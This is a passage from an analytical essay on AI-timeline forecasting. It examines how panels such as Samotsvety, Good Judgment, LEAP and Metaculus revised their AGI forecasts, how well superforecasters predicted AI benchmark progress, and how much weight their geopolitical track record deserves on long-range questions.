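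Only the experience with new systems is new evidence about AI, and relying less on priors could have produced the whole change without it. Epoch AI lists a model of "semi-informative priors", which is related to Laplace's rule but more elaborate. It gives transformative AI a 6% chance by 2030 and 11% by 2050, or about 9% by late 2042. Suppose a member's direct reasoning about AI gives 55% for the same date. Weighting the two equally produces a forecast of 32%, and reducing the prior's weight to 10% raises the forecast to 50%.

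Samotsvety's new definition and way of reasoning probably did more than ChatGPT to raise its forecast. As a rough comparison, the median Metaculus date for general AI moved only from 2040 at the end of October 2022 to 2039 in Epoch AI's review in early 2023. If ChatGPT had been decisive evidence, that larger group of forecasters should have moved more, though some may not have updated their answers.

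### Good Judgment's panel, September 2022 to May 2023

Good Judgment's panel answered the same question in two rounds, but its membership changed between them. In September 2022, the median reviewer gave a 67.5% chance that APS systems, Carlsmith's category of AI that can plan and outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, would be feasible by 2070. In May 2023, the median was 80%, so the odds were 1.9 times as high.

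In between, the original forecasters began to discuss the questions, 12 more joined, and OpenAI released GPT-4. The published median uses each person's last forecast, so it includes pre-GPT-4 answers from anyone who did not return in May. Medians from the intervening months would have helped to separate these causes, but Good Judgment did not publish any.

In September, nine of the 21 reviewers gave 80% or more, and 12 gave less. On a panel of 33, the median reaches 80% only if no more than 16 people answer below that. If none of the original reviewers had changed their answers, at least eight of the 12 newcomers would have had to answer 80% or more. The chance of that would be only about 9% if newcomers were as likely to give such answers as the original reviewers.

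More probably, the newcomers were much like the others and about five of them gave 80% or more. In that case, the median could have risen 12.5 points with only three of the 33 people moving from below 80% to above it, so the rise may not mean that the panel as a whole changed its mind about AI.

Over the same months, however, the panel's median probability for one step in Carlsmith's argument fell from 13.5% to 5%. This was the chance that misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity if all the earlier steps held. The panel's AGI forecasts can't be compared over time because they were published only for May 2023.

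### LEAP, summer 2025 to spring 2026

LEAP provides the cleanest evidence, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters the same question about 2040 in two surveys and compared their answers. That question was about AI's importance, not AGI. LEAP asked for an AGI date only in the second survey, so it cannot yet show how anyone's AGI date has changed.

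Panellists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver introduced in the book *On the Edge*. Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's descriptions. These are the top five levels:

| Level | Technology of the | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | Decade | Credit cards, social media |
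| 8 | Century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | Epoch | AI taking over humanity's dominant position on Earth |

The scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so each level represents about ten times the impact of the one below. A person's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by the probability they gave it. The average expected level rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and by 0.20 among experts, but barely changed among members of the public who answered both times, from 7.18 to 7.25. Taken literally, the superforecasters' change means about 2.5 times as much impact and the experts' about 1.6 times, though there is no unit for measuring a technology's impact.

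A forecaster's average rises by 0.39 if they move 39 percentage points of probability up one level, which would be a modest change of view about an important technology. It rises by the same amount if they move just 13 points from level 7 to level 10, which would mean taking seriously the possibility of AI that displaces humans. Much of the superforecasters' movement seems to have been around the middle of the scale. The level they most often considered likeliest was 7 in 2025, chosen by 38% of them, and 8 in 2026, chosen by 43%. Among experts, the share who considered level 8 likeliest rose from 38% to 53%.

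About 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. One level is a wide margin, the difference between credit cards and electricity, so the 74% could include many people who raised their answer slightly. It is surprising that as many as 11% lowered their answer this much during nine months of rapid progress. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others may have answered a difficult question differently the second time.

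Averaging removes much of this noise. If the individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, the 74% figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. Chance would then typically shift the average of 60 superforecasters by about 0.12, so a rise of 0.39 is very unlikely to be a fluke. The difference between the superforecasters' rise and the experts' is 0.19, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.13. It is plausible that superforecasters changed their minds faster than experts, but this comparison does not establish it.

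The result also excludes the roughly one-third of experts and superforecasters from LEAP's first three waves who did not stay, and their views may have changed differently.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Several individual forecasters have changed their published AGI dates more than once. FutureSearch charts the median forecasts of 14 of them and of the Metaculus community from 2023 to April 2026.

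Between 2023 and early 2025, most forecasters in the chart moved their dates earlier, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart groups the forecasts into four dates, so a revision made in January 2026 can appear under late 2025.

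Forecasts moved later in 2025, even though reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had brought large gains in mathematics and coding. FutureSearch loosely associates this shift with a period when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were most influential, and the return to earlier dates with Anthropic's progress. For the AI Futures Project, at least, the later dates came mostly from corrections to its forecasting model rather than from disappointing AI progress.

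Forecasts on Metaculus's four-condition question about general AI reversed in a similar way. The median for early 2023 comes from Epoch AI's review. The February 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the question page, and the September 2026 figure comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Another analysis, summarised by Longterm Wiki, is undated but probably comes from 2024 or 2025, because it gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2026.

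| When | Metaculus median for general AI |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| Early 2023 | 2039 |
| Probably 2024 or 2025 | Mid-2030 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 |
| September 2026 | February 2033 |

The 2026 figures imply that the median moved almost two and a half years earlier between February and the middle of the year, then nearly all the way back by September. That seems unlikely with about 1,800 forecasters. A copying error or a difference in how the figures were calculated is a more plausible explanation, so the November 2030 date may be about two years too early.

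*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that in 2026 its author's estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.3, slightly more than Samotsvety's change in 2022–23. The author was impressed by how well AI handled very large software tasks whose results are easy to check, but called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

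More forecasts changed after METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### Have forecasters reacted too slowly?

Forecasters who keep moving in the same direction may be absorbing the evidence too slowly. FutureSearch says that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. Someone who expects to give a higher probability next month already has a reason to raise their forecast now.

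A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Rises can still outnumber falls. A forecaster at 30% could expect an 80% chance of rising to 35% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%, because 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30. Four small rises for every large fall would then be reasonable, so a test for underreaction has to measure the size of the changes as well as their direction.

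The rule also applies to probabilities, not to median dates. A forecaster who believes AGI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year will predictably move the median date a year later every year, without making any mistake. A run of later dates can therefore occur without any error, but a run of earlier dates is more suspicious because the passage of time alone moves the median later.

Samotsvety, Good Judgment and LEAP each made only two forecasts, and a single revision can't show a pattern. FutureSearch's forecasters made enough revisions, but they moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, which doesn't look like gradual movement in one direction. They also don't provide 15 independent tests, because they all follow the same news and read one another. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026, but three successive moves in the same direction would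 happen one time in four even if each direction were equally likely every time.

The evidence of slow reactions is better on narrower questions. According to 80,000 Hours, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027. A year later they moved the date up to 2025, although AI could arguably already do it.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts in early 2025 were too low. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often lay halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one, and the faster trend continued. This may have been a reasonable hedge rather than an underreaction, because a forecaster who can't tell which of two trends will continue should forecast somewhere between them. If the faster trend continues, the hedged forecasts will be too slow on every benchmark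 at once, but those misses come from the same uncertainty and should count as little more than one miss.

The second reason is a mistake. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that on a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Anyone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two will repeatedly forecast too low. Todd had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

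Mowshowitz argues that many of the changes in November 2026 were also overdue, because AI companies had already described how fast they were moving and people should have been able to guess what METR would find inside Anthropic. The argument has some merit, but an outside evaluator's findings are different evidence from a company's account of its own progress, especially for anyone who distrusts the companies. METR's findings surprised Lifland and colleagues, who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

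Forecasters can also overreact. When The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast on Metaculus's easier question, about weakly general AI, was January 2026. This was about 25 years earlier than the median forecast in early 2020. By mid-2026, the median had moved to September 2027.

A proper test would track one panel's probability of AGI by a fixed year through several revisions. Sarma and colleagues think LEAP's repeated surveys may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. If LEAP asks its AGI question twice more, it will have two revisions by the same people, which is enough to begin checking whether the first predicts the second.

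## How accurate have superforecasters been about AI so far?

Superforecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability, and in the XPT they underestimated it more than subject experts did. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. In 2026, AI also passed several LEAP forecasts ahead of schedule, one of them by more than three years. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected little change by now. The errors are a reason to expect AGI earlier than superforecasters have predicted, but they probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

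### The first XPT results

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions covered weapons, energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

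On AI, the two groups were not equal. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
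| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but still not well. Because the event happened, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95, where lower is better. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The groups still tied overall because superforecasters were closer on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on both subjects, which made them more accurate on climate technology but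 less accurate on AI. The overall tie is therefore a poor guide to either group's accuracy on AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but the institute found no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation.

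An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result with different forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress the most, while the Metaculus community's forecasts and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Both this experiment and the XPT included the MATH benchmark, so their results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

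### LEAP forecasts that AI has overtaken

LEAP began in 2025, after ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, so its panellists had much better evidence than the XPT's. Several of their forecasts were still too low:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | – | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Well below 23% | 14% | At least 33% |
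| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. According to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of experts expected AI to score 90% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Across the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. Even Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

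Epoch AI reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Its forecasts were nearly exact on a set of open-ended machine learning problems, too low on cybersecurity tasks (62%, against a result of 82%), and too high on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88%, against a result of 81%). Errors in both directions are consistent with a group that had no strong bias. LEAP's low forecasts therefore can't be explained by progress that nobody could have predicted.

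The coding result is less clear than the table suggests. In November and December 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, four or five years earlier than the median expert had expected. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems. Either way, the forecast for 2026 was too low, but each problem moves the score by almost seven points. Forecasts also varied widely,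 with a quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

Most of the increase in METR's time horizon that the panel expected for 2026 had happened before the survey closed. Todd had forecast a time horizon of 6 hours for the end of the year and in October thought that was on track.

Panellists underestimated how much work AI would assist with by the end of 2025, possibly because the survey gave them a low starting figure. Most expected 4%, while Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. The starting figure was 2%, which the researchers behind that estimate later revised to about 4.1% for November 2024. If the figures are comparable, the share of work assisted by AI grew by about 40%, so the panellists overestimated growth by expecting the share to double.

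The question about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved only one, shows how much wording can matter. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. About a year later, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution. But the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panellists who gave low probabilities said this made the earlier dates almost impossible however good AI became. Low forecasts made for that reason don't show that the forecasters underestimated AI.

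Some panellists doubted that current systems could produce the new concepts needed to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and some dismissed companies' statements. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind had predicted that his company, working with mathematicians, would solve one of the seven problems in about 12 to 18 months. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Panellists with high forecasts treated his prediction as strong evidence. An expert on the other side quoted the president of the institute that awards the prize, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. OpenAI, a competitor of DeepMind, published a solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026, slightly later than DeepMind's head had predicted for his own company.

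### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with what had happened since early 2025:

| Forecasts by | Todd's assessment |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | Underestimated progress the most |
| AI experts | Better, but still too slow |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too optimistic |
| "AI 2027" | Events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace |
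| Todd, in a March 2025 article | About three forecasts on track, three or four too slow |
| Todd, on the LEAP panel | Three results within his stated ranges, two misses that were much too slow |

Almost nobody forecast AI's progress in mathematics well. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making original discoveries.

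AI companies' revenue exceeded even some forecasts by people who expected very fast progress. The "AI 2027" scenario projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Forecasters in the AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Todd's forecast may be too high, with a median of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

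Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee says AI's capabilities are growing faster than they are being put to use, like a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because new products have to spread from city to city and satisfy one regulator after another. So far, this account of slow adoption fits the economic statistics much better than it fits AI companies' revenue.

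Todd's ranking of the groups is harder to support than his main finding that most forecasts were too low. On LEAP, superforecasters and experts gave such similar answers that a few questions can't show which group is more accurate. The XPT is better evidence that superforecasters were further off than experts, at least in 2022. Company leaders look good partly because of how Todd judges them. He suggests that a reader who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. An extra year matters little for a product launch, but it means the wait could be three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, a two-year AGI forecast made in January 2025 would mean any time from 2027 to 2031.

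Todd also chose which forecasts to score. He had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he found that events had moved faster than he expected. He is open about his own errors, but a scorer who included more questions about robots, drug approvals or the reliability of AI in ordinary offices might have got different results. This objection applies less to the institute's scoring of the XPT, which covered every question that had an answer.

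Scoring forecasts before their deadline creates another bias, even if the scorer is neutral. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over, so early scoring finds underestimates first. Todd's revenue forecast was a possible overestimate that couldn't be confirmed early. LEAP's superforecasters also expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. If that is far too optimistic, it won't count against them for many years. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, where AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast in 2026, but it makes the overall record look more one-sided than it may turn out to be.

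### When would AI match the superforecasters?

Superforecasters have also had to forecast AI's progress at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often concern one-off events.

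In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute's own trend line reached parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

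LEAP's fifth wave then included a question about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In its February 2026 summary of the results, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the word "bullish". Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates had also argued that beating the benchmark would not mean much. They noted that the human score came from a single round in 2024, that many questions rewarded access to data rather than judgment, and that developers could keep submitting systems until one scored well by luck. The institute's full report included these doubts, but its shorter summary left most of them out. The complaint about "bullish" is fair, although the summary did mention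 that people disputed the milestone's significance, and the dates themselves were correct.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that, by July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On an early table of dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

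"Indistinguishable" here means only that the institute's test could not rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system the *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a shortfall at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems it was about 0.15. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead.

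Good Judgment argued in *Not So Fast* that the comparison was unfair. The superforecasters had answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, whereas they normally discuss each question and revise their forecasts. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also doubted that the market questions tested judgment, since one was about whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. AI systems might also simply be copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994 when the institute showed them to the model.

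The objection to the old baseline is strong, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's argument about teamwork is weaker because it relies on the original tournament's finding that teams outperform individuals, which is disputed in the later reanalysis of that tournament. The company also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters had held their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% on a single event improves a Brier score by less than 0.01.

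Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids the problem of an old baseline. In each tournament, ten of its best human forecasters, known as Pros, answer the same new questions as a team of the ten best AI bots, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. A score below zero means that the bots did worse:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
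| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) finds no significant difference between the Pro and bot teams in the latest round. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring. In Metaculus's spring results, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Good Judgment's July claim that the Pros were winning "by a large margin" doesn't fit either 2026 tournament. These Pros are not necessarily superforecasters in the strict sense, but the results make parity between humans and bots much more believable than ForecastBench alone could.

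Some forecasters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he thinks they are close to doing so. He used to believe that forecasting depended on judgment people acquire by living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgment because thorough analysis would take them too long, whereas AI can do a week of research in half an hour.

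The superforecasters' date of 2028 was the best of LEAP's three, and it may still prove right because it was for beating the human score rather than matching it. But a straight-line extrapolation made in October 2025 did at least as well as any group of people. The same method would have failed on Metaculus, where the bots had fallen further behind by mid-2025 but the trend did not continue.

### What do these errors imply for AGI dates?

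The XPT's four AI results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', but how strongly depends on how independent the results are. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, the MMLU result 3.5 times, the QuALITY result 2.2 times and the Olympiad medal 3.7 times. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view, and someone who began with no preference between the two views would end up 98% sure of the experts'.

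But the four results aren't independent. Better language models raised all the scores, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would have been wrong on every question. If a single cause decided all four results, together they provide about as much evidence as one typical result, a ratio of roughly 3, which would leave the same person about 74% sure. The right figure is somewhere between that and the figure for independent results. The LEAP misses also add less evidence than they seem to, because scores on FrontierMath, the coding problems and METR's tasks all rose with the same models.

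When AI progresses faster than forecasters expected, they have to decide how much to revise their later forecasts. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2028, about two years later, and AGI to arrive in 2047, about 21 years later, assuming it arrives this century. Suppose AI reaches the eight-hour milestone in 2027 instead, after one year. If everything after that takes as long as they expected, AGI moves to 2046. If they also overestimated the total time to AGI by a factor of two, it moves to about 2036. Forecasters can't tell from the benchmark which revision is right.

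Forecasters who put AGI late because they thought AI would be slow to learn mathematics and programming have been wrong about the pace. Those who expected AI to master these subjects but struggle with poorly defined work have not been tested much. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, though the difference could be chance. Most respondents followed AI closely, and few expected human-level AI to take more than 15 years, so the comparison is weak evidence about forecasters who expect AGI in the 2060s.

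The correct forecasts about GDP and employment don't favour late AGI dates either, because both sides made them. Todd expected rapid progress but still predicted little economic effect by now, as did most people who expected AGI later. Revenue is a better test of adoption, and even the optimists underestimated it.

Forecasters may also have corrected some of their errors already. The XPT results reflect opinions from 2022, and LEAP's superforecasters gave their 2047 date after seeing most of these surprises. Moving that date earlier because of the XPT could count the same evidence twice. AI has since kept overtaking LEAP's own forecasts, which is a stronger reason to move the date.

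So far, forecasters' accuracy has shown little relation to their views of the distant future. In the XPT, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. A link between skill at forecasting AI and predicted AGI dates could still exist, because most of those catastrophes had little to do with the arrival of AGI, and the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about other topics, such as hydrogen prices. LEAP is better suited to finding such a link. The institute plans to identify its most accurate panellists on questions such as the coding benchmark and examine their other beliefs.

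The next direct test comes in 2030, the first deadline for the XPT's question on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom has affirmed it by then, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, by 99 to 91.

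## Does a record in geopolitics justify trusting superforecasters about AGI?

A good record in geopolitics justifies giving superforecasters some weight on AGI, but not adopting their dates outright. Their calibration probably carries over to other subjects, but nobody has tested whether they can tell decades ahead which events will happen. The best long-range study found skill over 25 years, though generalists had no advantage. The weight given to each team also matters a great deal. Combining Good Judgment's forecast of AGI by 2043 with Samotsvety's gives a probability of 18% or 38%, depending on which team receives three quarters of the weight.

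### The case for deference

Deferring to a forecaster means moving one's own probability towards theirs because of their record, even if their reasons are unpersuasive. One argument for doing so is that calibration is partly a general skill. The original tournament had roughly 500 questions, and nobody could have been a specialist in all the subjects they covered. Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School conference that superforecasters stand out for their habits of mind rather than for insider knowledge. They think in probabilities, revise their beliefs as evidence arrives and commit to specific numbers, and none of these habits depends on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the XPT were about as accurate overall as experts answering in their own fields.

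Superforecasters also have less at stake than AI company employees, who may own shares that rise in value if investors expect AGI soon. Superforecasters earned their reputation by being accurate. They aren't entirely disinterested, since Good Judgment sells human forecasts and some superforecasters work on AI, but few of them would earn more if people came to expect AGI by 2035 rather than 2065.

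Good Judgment's panel reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk. In a footnote to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith suggests that much depends on how heavily people weigh considerations, rather than on which ones they have thought of. Successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing. Two people can agree that the same ten arguments about AGI all have some force and still give probabilities of 20% and 60%. If superforecasters are unusually good at weighing arguments, their probabilities will be better than other people's even though their written reasons look ordinary. Readers who wait to be persuaded by those reasons will then ignore the probabilities, which are the most valuable part of the forecast.

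The XPT is consistent with this account. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. A disagreement about weights would persist after the two sides exchanged arguments, and a record of accuracy would be a natural way to choose between them. But stubbornness would also leave both sides' views unchanged.

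### The case against

Superforecasters earned their records on questions that stayed open for about 100 days on average. Good Judgment's panel was forecasting about 70 times as far ahead when it estimated the chance of AGI by 2043. Much of the information that decides a three-month question is already in the news, and forecasters can revise their answers as more comes out. A 20-year question depends on future inventions and on laws that nobody has proposed yet.

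Forecasters also learn from short-term questions whether they are too confident. Someone who answers a hundred a year can check their confidence against a hundred outcomes, but nobody has had that feedback on a date for AGI. And because AGI has no close precedent, even the choice of base rate is open to dispute.

This weakens the argument about weighing considerations. Forecasters learn how much weight to give an argument by seeing how similar arguments turned out, and the right weights may differ between subjects. In the XPT, caution helped superforecasters' forecasts on climate technology but hurt their forecasts on AI.

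Critics also object that few generalist forecasters have studied AI deeply. This objection applies less to Good Judgment's panel, which included people with AI expertise and reviewed Carlsmith's report. More study might not have changed the forecasts, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after weeks of study.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

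The direct way to test whether people can forecast decades ahead is to collect many forecasts and wait. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that each such experiment takes at least ten years, and that most arguments on the subject rely on anecdotes instead. Supporters of long-range forecasting list predictions that came true, while skeptics list famous failures.

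Tetlock already had better evidence from forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his study of expert judgment. He had asked people to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score all of their answers. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for two subjects: which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which would undergo border changes or lose territory to secession.

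| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which change occurred within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' Brier score, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from always forecasting no change (approximate) | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Increase in error for each further year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Forecasters of both nuclear proliferation and border changes generally did better than a formula that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance, so some skill lasted for decades. On nuclear weapons, specialists were clearly more accurate than people from other fields. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and everyone's error grew two and a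 half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons.

The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The successes on nuclear weapons depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and AI has recently moved much faster than either subject.

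It is unclear whether AGI is more like nuclear weapons or borders as a forecasting subject. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did well on nuclear weapons because the engineering needed to build a bomb follows from well-understood principles, whereas no comparable science explains when borders change. As with nuclear weapons, only a few organisations are close to the frontier of AGI, and outsiders can track some of their resources. But nobody knows what it takes to build AGI, so specialists can't count the remaining steps as they could for a bomb. Specialists deserve more weight than generalists if AGI is like nuclear weapons, but about the same weight if it is like borders, in which case both groups' errors will grow quickly as they forecast further ahead.

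Neither comparison gives generalists an advantage, but the generalists in this study were well-educated people from other fields, and nobody had selected them for accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues put the benefit of selecting superforecasters at 25–40% on short-range questions. No one knows whether any of that benefit remains on 25-year questions.

Pooling people's forecasts held up better, with the largest gain at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method. The gain is a reason to prefer a panel's forecast to an individual's, and the simple average's performance supports the simple summaries that most AGI panels use.

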